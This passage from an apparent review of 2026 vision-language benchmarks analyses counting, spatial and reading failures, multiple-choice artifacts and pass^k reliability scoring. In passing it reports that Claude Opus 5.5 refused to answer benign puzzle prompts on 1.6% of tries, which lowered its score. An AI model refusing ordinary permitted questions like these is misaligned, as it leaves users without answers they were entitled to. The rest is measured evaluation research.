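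Yin and colleagues varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering and found that more reasoning helped, but not steadily. A little reasoning was better than none in every domain. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising for objects, scenes, the digital world and agents, but levelled off or fell for living things, academics and documents. They also found that the model could get stuck repeating its reasoning. Even so, the highest setting beat the low one in all seven domains, and by 5.2 points overall. Part of that difference may be due to selection, because the last panel included GPT-5.4 at its low setting.

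Despite its variety, WorldBench ranks models much as older tests do. Across the open models the researchers ran themselves, WorldBench scores had an average correlation of 0.94 with those on three other benchmarks. Yin and colleagues point out that this was the lowest average among the four tests, but it is still close to 1. The models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which tends to produce a high correlation between any sensible tests.

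### How much multiple choice can move a score

WorldBench differs from AdVQA and AVQA in giving the model four answers to choose from. This makes marking easy, but some correct answers will be guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, 64.0% corresponds to answering 52% of the questions without guessing, and 56.6% to answering 42%. Real models don't guess at random, so they do better if they can rule out some options and worse if a wrong option seems especially plausible.

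The options can also reveal the correct answer. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six sets of multiple-choice questions about videos. Without the video, the model still scored well above chance. Yin and colleagues report no test without the pictures, so it is unclear how many WorldBench questions a model could answer from the text alone.

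When Piercy and colleagues removed the answer options and had other models grade Gemini's free answers, its scores fell by 10 to 58 points, depending on the question set and the grader. Much of this drop came from the grading. When another model instead matched each free answer to the nearest option, the scores were only 7 to 19 points below the multiple-choice scores.

They also ran three systems that search a video step by step, and hid the options until the search was over. The systems scored within 3.4 points of their results with the options visible from the start, so the options mainly helped them choose the final answer and hardly helped them find the evidence. Videos require more searching than single pictures, but the effect on WorldBench could be similar.

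The way a test prints its options matters too. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tried 48 formats on seven models and five VQA datasets. They labelled the options with capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and varied the punctuation after each label and between the options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a model's preference for a particular position, such as the first, would not affect the result.

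On the dataset A-OKVQA, the model LLaVA-OV scored 89.85% when the options were labeled in the style "A." and separated by commas. It scored 42.40% when they were labeled in the style "(a)" and placed on separate lines, and 3.82% with "(a)" and commas. One cause is that models divide text into chunks called tokens, and some models read "(a" as a single token, so the letter they are supposed to give as the answer never appears by itself.

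These collapses provide almost no evidence about the models' vision, because the marking accepted only an exact label. In the 42.40% case, only 47.47% of LLaVA-OV's answers were valid labels, and about 89% of those were right, as good as its normal score. Rosenthal and colleagues consider invalid answers a minor factor across the whole study, but such answers account for the largest drops on A-OKVQA.

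WorldBench largely avoids this problem. It prints each option on its own line after a capital letter and a colon, a format that suited all seven models on A-OKVQA. Its marking program also accepts answers in several forms and finds a valid letter in more than 99% of responses.

Smaller shifts are harder to rule out. On V\*Bench, which tests small details in large pictures, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% across the 48 formats, and Gemma-3-27B between 41.8% and 47.7%. Shifts of that size could easily reorder the middle of the WorldBench ranking, where five models scored between 52.5% and 53.7%. They could also put Gemini 3 Flash, at 61.8%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they could not plausibly bring either model near 100%.

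Researchers disagree about whether multiple-choice tests at least rank models correctly. Rosenthal and colleagues compared rankings from multiple-choice and free answers using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They found a τ of 0.67 on V\*Bench but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA.

The A-OKVQA result probably exaggerates the problem. Five of the seven models averaged between 78% and 82% on multiple choice, so small differences decided their order. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 86.8% to 30.3% without the options, but the free answers may have received too little credit. The grader compared each one with a single reference, and a question without options can have several good answers.

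*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives more favourable evidence for multiple-choice tests. Its researchers turned open questions from three VQA datasets into multiple-choice ones. The results correlated with a language model's grading of free answers at 0.85 for VQA v2, 0.71 for OK-VQA and 0.97 for VizWiz. Marking free answers by fixed rules gave correlations between 0.00 and 0.19. A well-made multiple-choice test can therefore rank models better than strict marking of free answers, even if the options make all the models look more capable.

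### Models released since

Neither comparison includes the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models of late 2026. Yin and colleagues' project page for WorldBench lists the same 15 models as their paper. We therefore can't conclude from these results that today's best models still miscount four times in ten.

The closest recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which was not built around models' failures on everyday pictures. It has 161 tasks about scientific images, and models may run code and use tools to inspect the images. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, answering 103 tasks correctly in all three attempts, two more than GPT-6 Astra. The top WorldBench score is also 64%, but this is a coincidence, since the tasks and scoring are different. As with GPT-5.4's longer reasoning, extra effort did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often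 as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% compared with 59%.

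## From single failures to repeated reliability

When a question fools a model once, the reason is unclear. The error may be due to chance, the model may misread that picture every time, or it may lack a skill that many other questions also need. Repeating the question, as Santelmo and colleagues did, helps rule out chance. Finding out whether the problem extends beyond one picture also requires writing similar questions.

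Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did both in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their test has 544 short prompts in families of four, and 316 of the prompts include an image. Google DeepMind launched it on 24 November 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The results cover the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models missing from Blind-Spots-Bench and WorldBench.

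### From shared blunders to families of four

The researchers started with posts on X and Reddit in which people showed new models making silly mistakes. They used these posts, along with public lists of failures and school-level exams, to choose 23 categories of ability to test, such as counting objects, following drawn arrows and reversing strings of letters. They then wrote new questions for each category so that models could not have seen them.

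Each new question, called a seed, had to test one ability, be easy to explain and need no special knowledge. A wrong answer also had to look absurd coming from a leading model. At least one of five models had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5). This left 321 seeds.

The researchers next tried to write four variants of every seed, keeping only variants that fooled at least one model, again in four tries each. By then they had added Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 to the panel. They dropped six seeds for which they could not find four such variants.

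The variants change more than the wording. In one published family, the seed shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. One variant shows a neon sign and asks about the third letter of each word, another asks about every vowel in a phrase, and the last asks about the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. The picture, the rule and the answer all change, while the ability being tested is meant to stay the same. VQA-Rephrasings changed only the wording.

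Four people then tried each of the 315 remaining seeds, with pen and paper but no calculator, web search or AI. Kelly and colleagues kept a family if at least three of the four solved its seed, which left 251 families. An audit removed another 115 because the seed or at least two variants were ambiguous, had a wrong reference answer, changed the task or caused trouble for the automatic grader. The researchers also dropped one variant from each of the 136 surviving families, leaving families of four.

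The audit rejected almost half of the families that had passed the human check. Earlier, a reviewer had examined the 248 wrong answers people gave to the seeds and blamed the question for only four. Some of the audit's rejections concerned variants, which nobody outside the project had tried to solve. Even so, having a few people answer a question correctly apparently does little to rule out flaws in it, and even less to rule out flaws in its variants.

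### Counting successes over several tries

If a programmer can run automatic tests on several candidate programs, only one has to work. Researchers therefore often score code-writing models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. A customer-service agent has to get things right every time, so *τ-bench* (2024), a test of such agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed.

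Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each model. If c of the n tries are correct, the scores for that prompt are

pass@1 = c / n

pass@4 = 1 − C(n − c, 4) / C(n, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(n, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries out of c. With six tries, there are 15 ways to choose four, and the possible scores are:

| Correct tries out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
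|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the observed accuracy to the fourth power is simpler, but on average it overstates how reliable a model is. For five correct tries out of six, it gives 48% instead of 33%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns of a similar bias in pass@k, where the corresponding shortcut makes scores consistently too low.

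The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers four closely related prompts correctly on all four tries at each:

family pass^4 = pass^4 (prompt 1) × pass^4 (prompt 2) × pass^4 (prompt 3) × pass^4 (prompt 4)

Suppose a model tries each of the four prompts in a family six times. It gets three prompts right every time and the fourth right five times. It is right on 23 of 24 tries, or 95.8%, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

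The table shows the scores of seven of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
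| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but more than 29 points behind on family pass^4. Part of that gap comes from Opus refusing to answer on 1.6% of tries. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%. The scores are also imprecise because there are only 136 families. The 95% margin is 4.3 points either way for Astra and 7.6 for Opus.

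### Twelve prompts behind almost all of one model's errors

Astra succeeds on all sixteen tries in 92.4% of families. If every try had the same 97.8% chance of success, independently of the others, the figure would be about 70% (0.978<sup>16</sup>). The actual score is much higher because Astra's errors cluster on a few prompts, so they affect only a few families.

The published figures are enough to work out how strong this clustering is. Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 tries, and the only pattern that fits all its scores is that it failed eleven prompts on all six tries, a twelfth on five, and two others once each. The first twelve prompts belong to nine families, which score zero or close to it. The two single errors each leave a family with a score of 1/3. The remaining 125 families are perfect, so the average across all families is (125 + 2/3) / 136, or 92.4%.

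*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that independence between tries has to be justified, and that running more tries does not establish it. Here the tries at one prompt may well be independent, but the 70% figure is wrong because it is calculated as if every prompt were equally hard. Astra's chance of success seems to be close to 100% on most prompts and close to zero on about a dozen.

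Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail easy tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability. They base this on family pass@4, the chance of at least one right answer in sixteen tries across a family of four prompts, which is at least 99.3% for the top twelve models. But a model can reach 100% on this measure while failing three of the four prompts every time. Pass@4 on single prompts is a better guide, and for Astra it is only 0.4 points above pass^4, so asking Astra the same question again would almost never help.

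Weaker models are less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's pass@4 is 31 points above its pass^4, so on many prompts it succeeds on some tries and fails on others. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed all six times, and about half from prompts on which its answers varied.

### Whether one failure predicts the next

Models seldom fail all four prompts in a family. Among the top twelve models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one prompt, and the model solved the other three on every try. A model that can't count overlapping objects at all should fail all four prompts in a family that requires this.

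Kelly and colleagues also compared family pass^4 with the score a model would get if its failures on a family's four prompts were unrelated, which is pass^4 raised to the fourth power. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that score would be 0.938<sup>4</sup>, or 77.4%, and the actual score is 80.5%. The gap ranged from 1.9 to 7.8 points across the top twelve models. Failures therefore cluster only weakly within families, although they cluster strongly on single prompts.

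*MortarBench* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its researchers asked models each question about mortgage applications with two sets of documents. Models that got a question wrong with the first set were 3 to 10.7 times more likely, depending on the model, to get it wrong with the second. The researchers concluded that most errors came from consistent false beliefs and few from chance.

The two results are closer than they look because the researchers measured the link in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* reports a correlation within families of between 0.09 and 0.20. If a model fails 5% of prompts and the correlation is 0.15, then after failing one prompt, its chance of failing another from the same family is 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 19%. After solving one, its chance of failing another is 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4%. A second failure is therefore about 4.5 times as likely after a failure as after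 a success, but even after a failure, the model solves the second prompt about four times out of five.

Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. At least two models made errors in 122 of the 136 families, and in 83 of these a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed tries. In families where three or more models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failures on average. If each model had failed on a random prompt in the family, the figure would have been 43%.

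In the most extreme published case, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of a spatial question. The models failed it on 78 of 108 tries, but failed only 11 times on the other three prompts combined. The variant passed the audit, so it may contain a detail that most current models misread. But the four human solvers saw only the seed, so nobody knows how many people would get the variant right. A few faulty reference answers would matter more as models improve. Astra failed nine families, and if three of those failures were due only to faulty reference answers, correcting the answers would add 2.2 points to its score.

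### More reasoning helps with letters more than with pictures

The table gives family pass^4 by type of task for three models. The last column shows how much the average score of all 18 models rose from low to the highest reasoning effort. That column combines the published gains for narrower categories, weighted by the number of families in each.

| Type of task | Families | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gain from more reasoning |
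|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 40 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 23.2 |
| Reasoning and language | 18 | 88.9 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 17.5 |
| Space and position | 27 | 90.1 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 14.7 |
| Vision | 51 | 90.2 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 3.8 |

The leading models differ most on vision. Astra's lower score on reasoning and language comes from just two failed families out of 18.

With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, a group that includes sorting lists, editing strings and following formatting rules. On vision it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The vision gain was probably smaller because longer reasoning about a picture often builds on the same misreading, whereas a model can check each step of a letter-by-letter procedure in writing. A ceiling can't explain the difference, since the vision score still had plenty of room to improve.

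The gain was smallest for counting objects, at 1.9 points, and for following arrows and other pointers, at 2.0. Eight of the 18 models did worse on vision at their highest effort than at low effort. Most of these drops were small enough to be due to chance, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% to 55.7%, so the average does not show how much the models differed.

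Other researchers have seen the same unevenness on visual tasks. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), turning on a thinking mode raised the average accuracy of 12 models by only 0.9 points, because losses on other tasks offset gains of almost 14 points on two tasks. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) reports that written reasoning improved the performance of an older model, GPT-4o, by 1.1% overall but helped little or not at all with counting patterns.

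### What went wrong in the wrong answers

The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers in total. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed response for each combination of model and prompt and assign it a cause. They then counted every wrong answer the model gave to that prompt under the same cause.

By this count, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Counting errors were also common among the failures in AdVQA and AVQA.

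Wrong answers were at least 1.9 times as frequent on prompts with images as on those without. Prompts with images made up 58% of all prompts but accounted for at least 73% of the wrong answers.

One of the 18 models under test assigned these causes. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand, but nobody labelled the full set. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling, it chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to perception. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, especially if both models misread the same pictures, though both had the reference answers.

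The percentages also reflect weak models' errors more than strong models' errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna together gave a third of the wrong answers, while Astra gave about 1%.

In 40% of the failed combinations of model and prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element (the second judge put this overall figure at 32%). This was true of 173 of the 303 counting errors. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, played a part in 16% of cases. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model responded to a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle when the researchers had changed its key condition.

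Small models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. The judge found 132 such combinations, and in 42 of them the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different one.

### People make mistakes on these questions too

One person answering alone got 90.8% of the retained seeds right. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher than that on a single try, although the models' figures also include the variants. So the best models are already more accurate than a person working alone on questions chosen to be easy for people and hard for models.

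Four new people would probably score a little under the reported human score of 90.8% on the final set, because the researchers kept a seed only if at least three of the original four people solved it, then calculated the score from those same answers. The score therefore could not have fallen below 75%. On all 315 candidate seeds, people scored 80.3%.

Nobody measured a human family pass^4. If a person had a 90.8% chance of being right on each try, with errors falling at random, they would get sixteen tries in a row right only about 21% of the time. A real person might do better by taking more care, or worse through boredom. Astra's 92.4% leaves room for improvement, but it is not evidence that Astra is less reliable than a person. The human check does show that most people can solve each seed, so a majority vote of the four would have solved all of them.

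Different categories are also hard for people and for models. On the candidate seeds, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76%). On the final seeds, the 18 models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and symbols. These percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The five models on the original panel showed the same order as the 18 models when tested on all the candidates. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

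Many of the human errors were clerical. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four people left one out or added one. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' worst categories, though they were two of the easiest for people.

The way the researchers chose the questions may have strengthened this contrast, because every seed had to fool at least one model. A letter puzzle may have had to be long or fiddly to do that, and people find such puzzles tiresome. With pictures, quite a plain question may have been enough.

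In the final set, questions that are easier for people are not necessarily easier for models. The models averaged 89% on the seeds that all four people solved and 93% on those that only three solved. Kelly and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 hardly changed, so questions that some people found hard do not explain it.

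### What the variants add, and what the filter still hides

Astra always fails about a dozen prompts, but its results on the variants show that it usually solves related ones. Its failures therefore probably come from something in the particular image or wording rather than a complete inability to judge directions or count. The variants differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which detail is responsible. Finding out would require changing one detail at a time, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they erased single objects.

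The variants also give a fairer measure of progress. A company could train its model to answer one notorious question about coffee mugs, but the family score would hardly rise unless the model also answered the related prompts correctly. Google DeepMind has kept 432 of the 544 prompts private, which makes them harder to train on.

Selection still affects the scores, because every prompt had to fool a model on the panel, but the filter was much milder than AdVQA's. Even at high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model on the panel, answers only 49.2% of the final prompts correctly four times in a row. About half of the questions could therefore have qualified through its errors alone, including many that a stronger model never got wrong. This helps explain why Astra made no errors on 530 of the prompts.

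None of the 18 models in the main comparison was on the panel, so they avoid the direct penalty that lowered the score of AdVQA's model in the loop. Sixteen of them came out after the researchers had finished writing. Five of the seven panel members appear in a separate list of older models, with family scores between 18.3% and 51.7%, and comparing these five with the newer models overstates the progress. But Gemini 3 Flash was not on the panel either, and it scored 31.7%, far below Gemini 4 Neon's 85.8%, so much of the improvement is probably real.

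The seven-model panel was also uneven, with three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Li found that text models lost 0.66 points when half of an eight-model panel came from their own family. Over four prompts, a penalty of that size would lower a Gemini or Claude model's family pass^4 by less than three points. Astra leads Gemini 4 Neon by 6.6 points, so the imbalance may have widened that lead but is unlikely to have created it.

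The filter affects one of the main findings more seriously. Kelly and colleagues report that models fail seeds and variants about equally often, but their selection procedure would tend to produce that result. The variants had to pass nearly the same test as the seeds, and where the audit had flagged none of the variants, the researchers dropped a redundant one that models found easiest. The similar failure rates therefore do not show how often an ordinary change to a question would make a model fail. Measuring that would require keeping variants whether or not a model got them wrong.

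Most of the images also differ from AdVQA's photographs. Gemini generated the majority, and the rest include diagrams, screenshots and photographs. Generated images can contain odd details that a camera would not produce. Gemini's images do not seem to have favoured Google's models, since OpenAI's had the highest scores on prompts with images.

Rojas reports that until 15 December 2026, anyone can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong and compete for $50,000 in prizes. The best submissions may shape later versions of the test. If those versions keep questions because GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon failed them, these models will face a penalty that did not apply to them this time.

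## Whether other tests of 2026 find the same weaknesses

Counting errors appear in AdVQA, AVQA, the EPFL students' questions and the error causes in *Humanity's First Exam*, and mistakes about text and position are also common. Models may be weak at these things, or people who want to fool a model may ask about them first.

A test that starts from a list of abilities can help separate the two explanations, because it gives a failure rate for each ability as well as examples of failures. The rates are easiest to interpret if the researchers keep every sound question, including the ones models answer correctly.

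### Twenty-one abilities compared

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions covering 21 visual abilities. Three adults, working separately, had to answer each question correctly within 60 seconds. The researchers also removed questions that a reader could answer without the picture.

Model failures still influenced the collection. After the human checks, the researchers dropped questions that models already found easy, but they do not say which models they used or how many questions they dropped. They also included some abilities because they had seen models fail at them. The scores therefore understate how well models would do on everyday questions. The ranking of the abilities is more trustworthy, because dropping easy questions would lower all the scores if the researchers applied the same rule to every ability, but it shouldn't by itself push counting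 to the bottom.

The table shows some of the abilities. A model gets credit for a question if at least one of its three answers is right. The last column comes from an earlier set of results for eight models, which the paper reports only for four abilities and the whole test.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Average of eight models | Failed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | 16.0% | 61.8% |
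| Reading the content of text | 137 | 45.3% | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Visual reasoning | 32 | 50.0% | 32.0% | 28.1% |
| Orientation and change of viewpoint | 108 | 56.5% | 39.2% | – |
| Recognising contours | 61 | 68.9% | 39.5% | 24.6% |
| Locating and understanding text | 327 | 63.9% | 40.3% | – |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 84.0% | 54.0% | – |
| Text layout and structure | 70 | 81.4% | 61.1% | – |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 89.9% | 62.6% | – |
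| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 65.6% | 46.2% | 16.0% |

Models score lowest on counting, by more than 15 points, even though a model needs only one right answer in three. But some of the counting questions may be harder than the researchers intended. One asks how many rings in a picture have the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. A person would have to count almost two rings a second without a mistake to finish within a minute. Four models gave answers between 16 and 171.

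Reading is a more uneven weakness, since models did fairly well on the layout of text but much worse on its exact content. In one picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". Four leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries, apparently substituting a likelier word for the one shown.

### Tasks that need more than one look

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate the questions in *An Exam for Active Observers*, and they describe no step that removed questions that models could answer. Their test, ActiveVision, appeared in July 2026 and has 17 tasks with five pictures each. For one task, the program draws a tangle of closed loops and records how many there are. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture, such as ropes lying on driftwood. Other tasks require following a path or comparing shapes in different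 parts of the picture. The researchers designed every task so that a short description of the picture would not contain the answer and a solver would have to keep looking back at the picture.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, answering 9 of 85 questions correctly (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 got three right. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question, so flaws in the generated images can't have made many of the expected answers wrong.

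The models undercounted by more as the true number grew. When they listed the points or regions along a curve, they usually made a mistake within the first two steps. When they compared two panels, they tended to report no difference.

These results show that models fail such tasks even when nobody has selected the questions because they fooled models. They don't show that counting is harder for models than other skills, because the test includes no tasks the models do well. Across six models, the success rate was about 9% on the five tasks that require scanning the whole picture, 3% on following paths and 6% on comparisons. The researchers also chose the tasks because they expected a single look not to be enough, and test designers can target weaknesses they expect, just as question writers do.

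Writing and running image-processing code helped. Three coding agents, built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the questions. Questions about paths remained difficult, and the agents answered 1, 3 and 10 out of 25 correctly. The code often marked a shadow or a texture as part of the path, and the agents did not detect the error in the images they had produced.

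Newer models may do much better on some of these tasks. In HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions, compared with 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference of 14 questions is too large to dismiss as luck, though these tasks may be easier than ActiveVision's.

### Inferring what the picture does not show

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 522 questions about images and videos to test judgements that people can often make from a photograph, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Human reviewers chose the questions, rejecting 85% of those submitted, and the paper does not describe choosing any because models failed them. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. The reviewers rejected questions that could be answered by looking more closely, so the test provides little evidence about plain counting or reading.

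Claude Opus 5 sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models, including itself, by their main cause. It worked from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without the picture. It attributed 53% of the errors to misreading something visible, 41% to a failed inference about something not directly shown, and 5% to faulty reasoning from the right facts. The first two groups are also hard to separate. Guo and colleagues count missing the decisive clue, the most common single cause at 21%, as failed inference, but it could equally be a failure to see.

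On still images, the share of misreadings rises to 66%. Nearly half of all errors on images involve the direction something faces, its size or distance, or objects that overlap in the picture but are at different depths. These resemble the position and direction errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

But these shares depend on the mix of questions, and a third of the questions in this test concern physical and spatial matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on that third, the same as its overall average. Like most of the other models, it did worst on questions about people's intentions and social roles, where it scored 46.1%. Spatial errors are therefore frequent in this test even though spatial questions are not unusually hard for models.

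Guo and colleagues found better evidence of a spatial weakness when they tested four pairings of a model with an agent program that let it inspect the images more closely. Total errors fell from 944 to 759. But enlarging a flat picture doesn't add information about depth, and errors in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101.

### When an essential part is missing

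Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, erased one essential part of an object in each of 452 photographs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They selected the photographs by hand and had people check the edits, and they do not report filtering the images by whether models failed on them. In October 2026, they asked nine models whether the part was visible.

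The models correctly answered "no" for 40% to 70% of the edited photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9%. The same models were right about 94% to 100% of the unedited photographs, so they could normally recognize and find the parts. All nine models failed on 73 of the edited photographs, and all nine succeeded on 72.

People gave the right answer for 98% of the edited photographs. This figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy, because Luo and colleagues redid any edit that at least two of the three annotators misjudged. Visible traces of editing may also have helped people notice the missing part.

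The errors resemble those caused by a language prior, except that the models seem to give the usual answer for a type of object, such as that bicycles have handlebars. After the models had answered, Luo and colleagues told them that a detector had not found the part, but between 44% and 85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to tell edited photographs from originals. Given one of each, the classifier would rank them correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the model's own immediate answers. The model may therefore detect that something is missing but lose that information before it answers. But the classifier may instead have learned to detect editing, since it did just as well on parts of the image far from the missing part.

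People who question a model about ordinary photographs will seldom catch it answering from what it expects instead of what the picture shows, because ordinary photographs rarely contain anything as unexpected as a bicycle without handlebars. Few of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from similar reliance on the familiar. Collections of adversarial questions may therefore understate how often models make this mistake.

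### Distances and numbers that models judge better than people

In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a task on which the best models beat people. The test shows a scene and describes a movement, such as sliding an object a certain number of centimetres to the left. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about the scene after the movement, without seeing the result. One set of questions uses real tabletops from robot videos, and the other uses simulated homes.

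| Question | Real: GPT-6 Astra | Real: people | Simulated: GPT-6 Astra | Simulated: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 93.5% | 87.8% | 75.0% | 70.6% |
| Which three are closest | 95.4% | 87.2% | 23.3% | 25.0% |
| How many are nearby | 82.3% | 63.5% | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Whether an object is within a given distance | 88.6% | 81.0% | 61.8% | 46.7% |
| Left or right | 95.0% | 86.7% | 98.0% | 86.7% |
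| All questions | 89.9% | 77.2% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

On the real scenes, GPT-6 Astra did better than people in every category, including questions about number. Claude Fable 5.1 also beat people overall, but the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did not. The human lead on simulated homes is based on 120 answers and could be due to chance.

This is consistent with the poor counting scores elsewhere. FlowBench marks the relevant objects with coloured dots and lists them in the question, so the model only has to decide which of them are close enough to include. In a crowded photograph, the model must also find every object, tell neighbours apart and avoid counting anything twice. The contrast suggests that these extra steps cause many of the counting errors.

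The human scores also need some caution. Twelve volunteers answered the questions about real scenes, but they saw a different subset from the models. Two of them said that judging centimetres from one picture felt unnatural. People also tended to answer as if nothing had moved. They were right on 84% of the questions where the movement didn't change the answer and on 68.5% of those where it did. The models may have seen the robot videos in training, since the videos are public.

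Training on 420,000 simulated questions raised the scores of three small open models on real scenes by 17 to 25 points, but all three got worse at counting nearby objects. Qwen3-VL-8B's counting score, for example, fell from 38.2% to 29.5%, even though its score on whether an object was within a given distance rose from 48.9% to 80.0%.

### How much of the picture a standard test requires

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) may help explain how models that have such trouble with detail can score high on standard tests. It tested seven open models on damaged images, mainly with POPE, a set of questions about whether a certain object is in a picture. The models scored between 94% and 98% with intact images. Without any image they scored 50% to 57%, close to guessing, so they could not answer the questions from the text alone. But with three quarters of the picture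 blacked out, they still scored 76% to 81%.

The researchers then blacked out only the object in question. In 67% to 94% of cases, the models still answered that it was present. Some of these answers are reasonable guesses, because the black shape keeps the object's outline and the rest of the scene gives hints. Replacing the object with something unrelated is a stricter test, since "yes" is then wrong. Six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time.

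On A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the models scored 38% to 51% without the picture, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the questions evidently need no picture, but more often a rough impression of the scene is enough. A model could therefore score well on such a test while failing to count the objects or notice a missing part. The study used small open models, and the leading models of late 2026 may depend more on detail.

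Several of the newer tests guard against questions that models can answer without seeing the image or video. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, and GPT-5.5 answered only two of ActiveVision's 85 questions from the text alone.

### Which weaknesses have independent support

Other tests support the weakness in counting most strongly. Question writers may inflate counting's share of the failures, but it also ranks last among HumanSightBench's 21 abilities, and models fail ActiveVision's counting tasks even though the questions were not filtered. The weakness seems to lie in finding and separating objects in crowded scenes.

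Errors about position also appear in both kinds of test, but "locating" is too broad a name for them. GPT-6 Astra can tell left from right between marked objects at least as well as people can. Models have more trouble following paths, judging depth and taking another viewpoint, though the evidence on paths comes mostly from models that have since been replaced.

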